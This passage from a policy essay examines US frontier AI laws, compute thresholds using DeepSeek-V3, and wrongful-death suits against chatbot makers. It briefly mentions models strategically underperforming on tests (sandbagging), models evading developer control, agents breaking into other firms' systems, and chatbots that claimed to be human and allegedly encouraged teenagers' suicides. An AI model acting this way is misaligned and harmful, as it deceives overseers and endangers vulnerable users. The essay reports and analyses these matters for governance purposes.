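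His point about small models is a good reason to regulate them too, but a poor reason to leave large ones alone. The bill expressly added its duties to those under other laws. Newsom himself mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous month, so Californians would not have been relying on SB 1047 by itself. He was right, however, that the bill could not adapt to cheap and dangerous models, because of the $100 million condition. (Evidence that developers can build capable models with far less computing has grown since.)

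The complaint about basic functions resembles Weld's argument that danger depends on what a system can act upon. Both have the same weakness when applied to general-purpose models, because a single model may summarise emails for one customer and help another to attack a water company.

Somebody has to evaluate "the system's actual risks," and a threshold can determine who, though Newsom presented the threshold and the evaluation as alternatives. SB 1047 used compute and cost only to determine which developers had to test their models. Whether a developer could then release a model depended on the risk it found. Without a rough cut-off, the state must either require everyone who trains a model, including students, to test whether it could help someone make bioweapons, or wait until someone notices a danger.

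GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* quotes Wiener calling the veto a "setback" for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supported the bill, replied to the veto message line by line on his blog, thezvi. He thought the choice was between requiring developers to build the most capable models safely and letting them build unsafe ones that the state would try to restrict afterwards.

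The objection to frontier-only rules has persisted. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that frontier developers can't and shouldn't be expected to do it alone. This is a strong argument for giving deployers duties too, but a hospital that buys a general-purpose model can't realistically find out whether the same model can design a pathogen.

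### Why liability gave way to transparency

After the veto, Newsom proposed that a group of researchers led by Li develop guardrails for future legislation. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took no position on any particular bill. It outlined an approach known as "trust but verify", which Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in detail in *Trust but Verify*. Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and publish the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

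The reasoning is that lawmakers lack evidence. If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public may suffer harm that rules could have prevented. Requiring companies to disclose what they know should give later lawmakers better evidence.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the shift from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53, the bill that replaced SB 1047, and that the legislature traded away safety and liability provisions.

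The lack of evidence is a good argument for requiring disclosure but a weaker one for giving up liability. A duty of reasonable care lets the developer, who usually knows most, choose the precautions and makes it pay if it chose carelessly, so lawmakers don't need to know which precautions work. A company's best objection is that nobody knows yet what a court would consider reasonable for a frontier model, so it might spend heavily on precautions that turn out to be useless, but it already faces this uncertainty under ordinary negligence law.

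Disclosure may make negligence claims easier to win. If a company publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, a victim can use the plan against the company in court. A victim can also compare the plan with rivals' plans.

### SB 53 and the revenue threshold

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and, according to the statutory definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A developer that passes this threshold is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had annual revenue of more than $500 million. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a rich company from avoiding the second category by training its models in a subsidiary with no revenue.

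All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model that states its intended uses and the restrictions on it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments of that risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden it to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

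In July 2025, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million so that the law would not overburden start-ups and other smaller companies. By September, according to the committee's later analysis, the legislature had raised the threshold to address the concerns of the bill's opponents. It had also removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

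A threshold based on the company has some advantages over one based on the model. A separate Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) points out that criteria based on compute may soon be out of date, and that American regulators often supervise whole companies in fields such as finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. A company also remains subject to the law between one model and the next, and its safety depends on its staff and habits as much as on any one training run.

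But revenue is a better measure of what a company can afford than of danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing on sale may be training a model as capable as any in the world. SB 53 requires it to publish a report when it releases that model, but not a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 1047's training-cost test would have covered the laboratory fully.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 provides for its threshold to change, but less directly. An agency would have revised the compute figure under the vetoed bill. SB 53 instead requires the California Department of Technology to report every year, starting in 2027, on whether the definitions need updating (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and the legislature has to make any changes.

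### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows, that version banned developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", much as SB 1047 would have. The chart classes the ban as strict liability, but a test of unreasonable risk seems closer to negligence, because a developer could deploy the model if its precautions had reduced the risk to a reasonable level.

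Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Further amendments in March 2026 replaced New York's thresholds with California's language. The Center for Data Innovation notes that they removed a $100 million minimum training cost and a rule for "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. Removing the rule for distilled models created the same gap as in Europe's guidelines, which don't count the compute used to train a parent model.

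Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first American law to require independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. Dunne (2026) sees the three laws as deliberately coordinated, with shared definitions and additions by each state.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
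| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Core duties | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Much the same | Much the same |
| Distinctive feature | Protection for whistleblowers | A state office to oversee developers | Annual independent audits |

California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, while New York gives them 72 hours. New York also exempts universities and limits its law to models developed or operated at least partly in the state, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out.

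The penalties are modest. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. The EU could fine the same company €15 million, and SB 1047's penalty for a first harmful breach could have exceeded $10 million.

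John Bailey defends the three states' approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute. He says mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments and is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, is less confident that transparency alone will do this. He points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and that the law provides no realistic way to demand a better one. He also expects trouble with the Illinois audits, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the law requires little more than competence and "generally accepted" standards in a field that has hardly any. Auditors may therefore compete for clients by being lenient.

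Bullock's criticisms show that these laws depend mainly on the prospect of embarrassment or a lawsuit to give companies a reason to write better plans. A company can publish a poor plan, follow it faithfully and harm people without breaking the transparency rules. The people it harms still have to rely on negligence or product liability, which apply to developers above and below the threshold.

### A threshold for protection: Illinois SB 3444

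Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, introduced by State Senator Bill Cunningham in February 2026, would have taken away some of those claims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected the developer of a frontier model from liability for a critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model.

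A critical harm was the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A model counted as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP or cost more than $100 million, whereas SB 1047 had required both.

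The shield would have removed liability for negligence. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion catastrophe, a developer that spends only $50 million on safety work is negligent, because it should have spent another $150 million. Under the shield, that developer would owe the victims nothing if the bill covered that kind of catastrophe and the developer had not been reckless and had published and followed its protocol.

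The thresholds could also shield large developers from liability for the worst harms. If a careless developer's model seriously injured 99 people and caused no great property damage, all of them could sue for negligence, but if it seriously injured 100, none of them could. A small company whose model fell below the frontier definition would remain liable for a disaster of any size, while a large one could escape liability for the same disaster. This reverses the usual argument for a capability threshold, that those who create greater dangers should do more about them.

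There is a reasonable case for some kind of liability shield. No AI company could pay for a $200 billion catastrophe, so a shield takes less from victims than it seems to, and it might persuade companies to publish and follow safety plans. But without a shield, the risk of losing everything it owns gives a company a strong reason to be careful, and victims would benefit from even partial payment. The bill's conditions for protection were also light. It listed the topics a protocol had to cover but set no standard for any of them, and a developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that its new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

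OpenAI supported SB 3444. PPC Land describes this as a shift from opposing restrictive bills to promoting one that critics found unusually permissive. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and made developers liable when their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told the magazine that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar.

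Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which opposed SB 3444, said that 90% of people polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The question he described did not mention the bill's conditions, so the poll shows opposition to immunity in general more than views on this bill.

SB 3444 never left committee. After three deadline extensions, the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Six weeks later, Pritzker signed SB 315.

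### Thresholds in Congress

By then, members of Congress were working on a national version of the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would make large frontier developers publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside assessment. For three years it would also override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

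Trahan's office presents the threshold partly as a way to relieve small developers. The draft would override laws including a Californian rule that makes developers of every size publish a summary of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that start-ups and open-source developers would no longer have to comply. For that duty, a federal threshold would exempt everyone except the largest companies, for whom it would add nothing. The draft would still preserve product liability and other common-law claims, so the neighbour could sue the purchasing agent's developer.

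Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework so far but opposes it as written, because courts might read the override broadly and strike down many more state laws than its sponsors intend. He also notes that it is unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored its auditor's advice. The sponsors had not formally introduced the full draft by early December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

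They did introduce its core on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. The bill has three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to publish reports and disclose incidents within 72 hours. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. If those figures reach $5 billion and $10 billion, a licensed outside organisation would assess the developer's work continuously.

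The spending test corrects much of the weakness in SB 53, because a laboratory with modest sales can no longer avoid the heavier duties while spending billions on development. With several thresholds, developers also gain less by staying just below any one of them.

The bill would require a developer to report a loss of control over its model even if nobody is hurt. Incidents that summer, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, strengthened the case for this rule. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The bill would override the state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports but leave general law in place. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session begins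 on 3 January 2027.

Senators have discussed a proposal closer to SB 1047. In September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Drawing on a Reuters report, Stan (2026) adds in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could block the release of unsafe models and that companies could challenge its decision in court. The senators had not yet published any text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue for a breach of the duty or whether only the government could enforce it, as in SB 1047.

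Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own, which Politico obtained in October. The draft would let the government block a model that might kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, but only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), outside evaluators would report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release.

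TechSpot mocked the 50-death threshold in Anthropic's draft, joking that killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". That would be fair criticism of SB 3444, which used a threshold to determine whether victims could sue. Anthropic's draft uses one to determine when the state may keep a product off the market before anyone has come to harm, a power drastic enough to reserve for grave dangers. But the threshold can't make the forecast reliable. A judge would have to decide whether an unreleased model might kill 50 people or only 40, based on evidence from evaluators whom the developer may pay.

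Anthropic's draft remains a company's proposal. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the new Congress to want heavier regulation than President Trump's administration does, so any bill they pass could face a veto.

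## DeepSeek-V3 and capable models below the line

Europe's AI Act and the American laws on frontier AI use training compute to decide which developers owe extra duties. A compute threshold makes sense only if models below it are clearly weaker than those above it. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that did about as well as several leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek had trained it with a third of the compute that triggers the European duties and a thirtieth of the American threshold.

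### Estimating V3's training compute

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) supplies both numbers needed for the estimate. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only some parts of its network for each token. Those parts come to 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb from the European example gives

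6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chip records support this figure. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours. If the figure is correct, each chip would have done about 340 trillion useful operations a second, roughly a third of the peak speed in the European example. Later stages of training added less than 5% to the chip-hours.

Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would count arithmetic the chips never did and give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the European threshold.

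Training DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed three months earlier, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

### How V3 and R1 compared with the leading models

DeepSeek tested V3 against OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others. The table gives some of the scores as percentages. The compute estimate for GPT-4o comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which took it from a public database maintained by the research group Epoch AI. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from Epoch AI itself.

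| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

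The Claude estimate is weak evidence here because Epoch AI inferred it from the model's test scores. That method assumes the link between compute and capability that V3 calls into question.

DeepSeek also chose the tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* makes a less flattering comparison, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and finds V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, a model about ten months older. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus was trained with roughly 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times V3's compute. So even by this measure, V3 matched a model above the European threshold.

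None of these models came near 10^26 FLOP, so the American threshold would have treated them all alike. V3 is a more immediate problem for the European threshold, which puts it in a different class from models of similar ability. (The European duties did not apply until August 2025.)

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company made it from V3's base model. Researchers first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and trained on the better outputs that resulted. A second round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less harmful. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, rates R1's reasoning as equal to that of OpenAI's o1, then among the best reasoning models.

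R1 and V3 share a base model, so R1's better reasoning came from the later training. According to *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models came closest to the best closed ones around the time of R1's release.

### Why compute and capability come apart

Larger training runs usually produce better models. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that more compute makes a model better at predicting text, that better prediction tends to bring new abilities, and that a model with more abilities can usually do more harm. Each of these relationships is loose, so compute is only a crude guide to danger.

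Better methods weaken the first link. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3, yet it scored lower on nearly all of DeepSeek's tests. Cleaner training data also helps. Hooker (2024) found in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% on a public leaderboard in two years. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer can use as much compute on a small model as on a large one by training it on more text.

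Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. Then in a little over three years, developers will be able to use 10^25 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. If the threshold stays at 10^26, the law will not apply to models as capable as the ones it was written to cover.

Developers can also make a model more capable through distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to write worked solutions in mathematics, coding and logic, and trained V3 on them. The European guidelines don't count the stronger model's compute. Including it would probably not have taken V3 past 10^25, because the published R1 took little more compute than V3. The omission matters more when a company distils a small model from a huge one.

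A trained model can also do better, without any more training compute, if it does more computation each time someone uses it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on each attempt of writing a working attack on a piece of software, and a quick test shows whether the attack works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 22 tries is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this threatens the entire approach of using training-compute thresholds, because extra computation could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. But he adds that returns often level off, and that a model of GPT-4's ability given 100,000 times the usual computation might be unable to make good use of most of it. In the example, 22 attempts would not help a model that has no chance of writing the attack.

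Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. For V3, that would be equivalent to between 1.6 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. (V3's published scores already include some of these gains.)

Tools have a similar effect. The model behind the purchasing agent could not order varnish remover until someone connected it to suppliers and gave it a way to pay, which took no training. Hooker adds that models able to search for current information or read whole books at once may be more dangerous in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

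According to Heim and Koessler, specialised AI tools, such as those that predict protein structure, also take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, therefore set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Hooker objects that one protein model had already exceeded this sixfold without appearing clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. She adds that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

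### How quickly other developers catch up

Running a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects several estimates of how fast. One is that the price per token for a given level of test performance may be falling between tenfold and a thousandfold a year, depending on the level. Another is that the cost of a correct answer has fallen 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics test MATH-500, but only about threefold a year on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

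These are the costs of using models, so they do not measure how fast the compute needed for training is falling. Lower costs do make repeated attempts more affordable. If the cost fell tenfold in a year, the 22 attempts at an attack would then cost about as much as two do today.

Open-weight models such as V3 are only months behind closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put V3 about ten months behind, and the newer Chinese model GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind the first closed model to score as well. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Its *Data Insights* puts the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months.

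The lag may be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Even so, Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leaders.

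These figures don't show how much compute the open-weight models took to train, and some of the models may well exceed the thresholds. But the figures suggest that restricting only the few leading companies will keep a dangerous ability out of public hands for about a year at most. Keeping it out for longer would require a law that also covers the developers just behind them.

More models are crossing the fixed thresholds. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast 77 models above 10^25 (90% range 51 to 119) and 24 above 10^26 (12 to 38) by the end of 2026, rising to 165 and 81 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Such counts are approximate because outsiders often have to infer a model's compute,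 as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are no longer advanced and misses capable ones that developers trained efficiently.

Kumar and Manning consider a moving threshold that would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one so far. This would keep the number of newly covered models at about 15 a year, but it would have missed V3. When DeepSeek released V3, the largest model on record was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Lowering it to about a thirtieth of the largest model's compute would have caught V3 but raised the number of models covered to more than 20 a year.

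### Compute as a first filter

Hooker concludes that the present thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She says that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. The formulas that relate compute to performance mostly predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, not whether it can help someone make a weapon. She adds that two models with the same training compute fall in the same class even if only one has had safety training.

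At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models and has argued against static thresholds in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds*. Cohere therefore has an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make her evidence wrong.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure, but they defend it as a first filter. A developer can calculate it easily before training begins, in time to require protection against theft. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Training with a lot of compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares students and small firms. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results, rather than compute, would then determine most of the safeguards.

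This answers some of Hooker's objections. If a model above the threshold is harmless, tests can show this and the developer can drop the precautions. The filter can't correct the opposite mistake of missing a dangerous model, because nobody has to test models below the threshold.

Leaving out V3 is a mistake of that kind. In 2024, Heim and Koessler classed models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP as below the frontier, and thought that covering them would be "a very cautious approach". By the end of that year, V3, whose training compute was in this range, performed much like models above it. Heim and Koessler had, however, suggested a safety margin of about tenfold to allow for later improvements. That margin would have lowered the European threshold to 10^24 FLOP, which would have covered V3.

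The drawback of a margin is that the threshold covers more models. Kumar and Manning report that by the end of 2023, 19 notable models were above 10^24 FLOP but only four were above 10^25. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would have added 15 models, most of them presumably weaker than V3.

A threshold may also encourage developers to stay below it, and *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that this gives them one more reason to find ways of using less compute. Heim and Koessler reply that the threshold is hard to evade by cutting compute alone, because a developer that does so without improving its methods gets a weaker model. DeepSeek already had good reasons to use less compute, since American export controls had made advanced chips scarce in China and efficient training saves money whatever the law requires.

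Recent work still uses training-compute thresholds as a filter but no longer relies on them alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways developers can make models more capable without crossing a threshold: using more computation when the model runs, distillation, and light retraining. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds growing agreement that training compute is useful for preliminary screening, but that governments also need to supervise how people run models. It examines ways to monitor and verify that use and to enforce rules on it.

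Supervision of this kind is much easier when a company runs the model on its own servers. Once DeepSeek had published V3's parameters, it could not see how many attempts other people were making with their copies. Ord considers adding a second threshold below 10^26 FLOP. But he warns that a threshold that included the computation used to run a model would be much harder to apply, because it would depend on what each user did with the model.

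Heim and Koessler write that tort law, which lets victims sue, and criminal law should "of course not hinge on compute thresholds". But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts might treat training compute as a sign of how much risk a system poses. The developer of a model like V3 could then argue that the model's modest training compute made the danger hard to foresee. A court should reject that argument if the developer's own tests had shown that the model performed as well as the leading ones.

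### Drawing the line by ability

A law could set its threshold by what a model can do, which is closer to what lawmakers worry about. But which models it covered would depend heavily on the test. By DeepSeek's figures, a threshold of 55% on the PhD-level science questions would have covered V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not GPT-4o. A threshold of 35% on short factual questions would have covered only GPT-4o.

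It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a slightly different request may bring it out. DeepSeek limited every model in its comparison to 8,192 tokens per answer. That limit is fair for comparing chatbots, but it could badly understate what a model can do for someone who lets it run overnight. A reasonable developer would expect some customers to do that, so it should test the model with ample computation and the tools those customers are likely to add.

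Heim and Koessler warn that developers can also manipulate test results. A company may pick tests its model does badly on, or train the model to fail them without removing the underlying skill. A model might even underperform strategically, which researchers call sandbagging. An outside tester would need deep access to the model to detect this, and few regulators have the staff to do it.

An ability threshold also comes too late to provide protection during the early stages of training, because nobody can test a model before training has begun. And if every developer had to run elaborate tests just to learn whether the law applied to it, students would again face a burden that a compute threshold spares them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore gives the two measures different functions. Compute is useful for identifying the models that need a closer look, but it is too imprecise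 a basis for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead.

### Drawing it by company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. If a covered company learned to train as efficiently as DeepSeek, its next model would still fall under the law. No one would have to decide how to count a mixture-of-experts model.

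But a newcomer's size is a poor guide to what it can build. V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, and a company with revenue well below the state laws' $500 million threshold could pay for many such runs. A company that downloads a capable model and removes its safeguards may be smaller still. Larger companies could try to avoid the law by having a contractor they do not own do the training, since rules that count affiliates' revenue might not cover the contractor.

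Spending thresholds also go out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in AI spending over three years might well have excluded Anthropic when it released Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, but the company now spends that much on computing about every ten days.

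A company threshold suits duties that belong to the whole organisation, such as protecting whistleblowers or keeping a safety team, but it is less suitable for deciding which models to test before release.

### Combining several criteria

Hooker would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for specific dangers, and give closer scrutiny to the top 5% to 10%. Regulators would know roughly how many models to expect, and V3 would probably have been among them. But the ranking needs data from every developer, including those with nothing dangerous to report. The share would also stay the same however many models were dangerous. If a fifth of the year's models could help someone attack a power grid, a rule covering the top tenth would miss at least half of them. Developers would also learn which measures counted most and hold their models back on those.

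With simpler combinations of criteria, coverage depends largely on whether a model must meet all of them or only one. Under SB 1047, a model was exempt if it fell below either the compute or the cost threshold. The European Commission could have used its power to add models below 10^25 FLOP to cover V3 if the rules had been in force, but only after someone noticed the model and the Commission acted. By then, a published model may have been copied thousands of times.

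A better rule would keep the full duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and require those between 10^24 and 10^25 to run a short set of standard tests before release. Developers in this lower range would take on the full duties if their models did as well as those above the line. On the figures for the end of 2023, 15 models would have needed the short tests. A year later, the rule would have caught V3 before DeepSeek published the parameters. It would not catch narrow biological models, which need a separate rule. A dishonest developer could still manipulate the short tests, but only by falsifying the results, whereas a developer can stay below a compute threshold without breaking any rule.

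## Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

Ordinary liability law has no compute threshold. Since 2024, American families have used it to sue chatbot developers over the deaths of relatives, several of them teenagers. The families claim that the chatbots helped to cause the deaths and that the companies should have seen the danger, not that the companies wanted anyone to die. The first prominent case was settled before a jury decided these questions, and most of the reported facts are still allegations.

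### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app whose chatbots play characters, from teachers and therapists to figures from fiction. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued its developer, Character Technologies, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, that February. Her allegations appear in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida on the defendants' attempt to have the case thrown out.

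Garcia alleged that Sewell began using the app in April 2023, talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and soon could not go a day without it. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In his last conversation, he told a character that he would "come home" to her, and the chatbot encouraged him to do so.

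She sued the company, its two founders and Google. Her main claims were strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She included Google because the founders had built an earlier chatbot model there and because it later supplied the computing power that Character.AI ran on. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the plaintiff would have a case if her allegations were true, so Conway made no finding about what happened to Sewell or why.

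The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. American courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. One mother had lost on that ground after she blamed a video game for inspiring another player to stab her son. Conway held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, and not from the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or any way to exclude indecent content, and chatbots that stammered, pretended to type and insisted they were real people.

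This distinction works well for an age check, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot says. It works less well when a chatbot imitates a human being, because the chatbot's claim to be real is both a design choice and an expression. Conway did not have to separate the two in May 2025, but a court that tries such a case will have to.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim, because users have a right to receive the chatbots' output. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared their chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, but had not explained why words assembled by a language model express anything. If higher courts decide that such output is protected speech, claims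 about a chatbot's output will be much harder to win, though claims about a missing age check will probably survive.

She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Garcia had not alleged offensive physical contact, which Florida courts typically require, and the conduct was directed at her son when Garcia was not present.

A Character.AI spokesperson said the court was "not ready to rule on all of Character.AI's arguments at this stage", Legal Newsline reported. The court had still not done so when the company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The judge dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents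 did not disclose the terms, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported.

The settlement leaves other families with little precedent to rely on. Conway's ruling is one trial judge's view of untested allegations, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. It also alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt.

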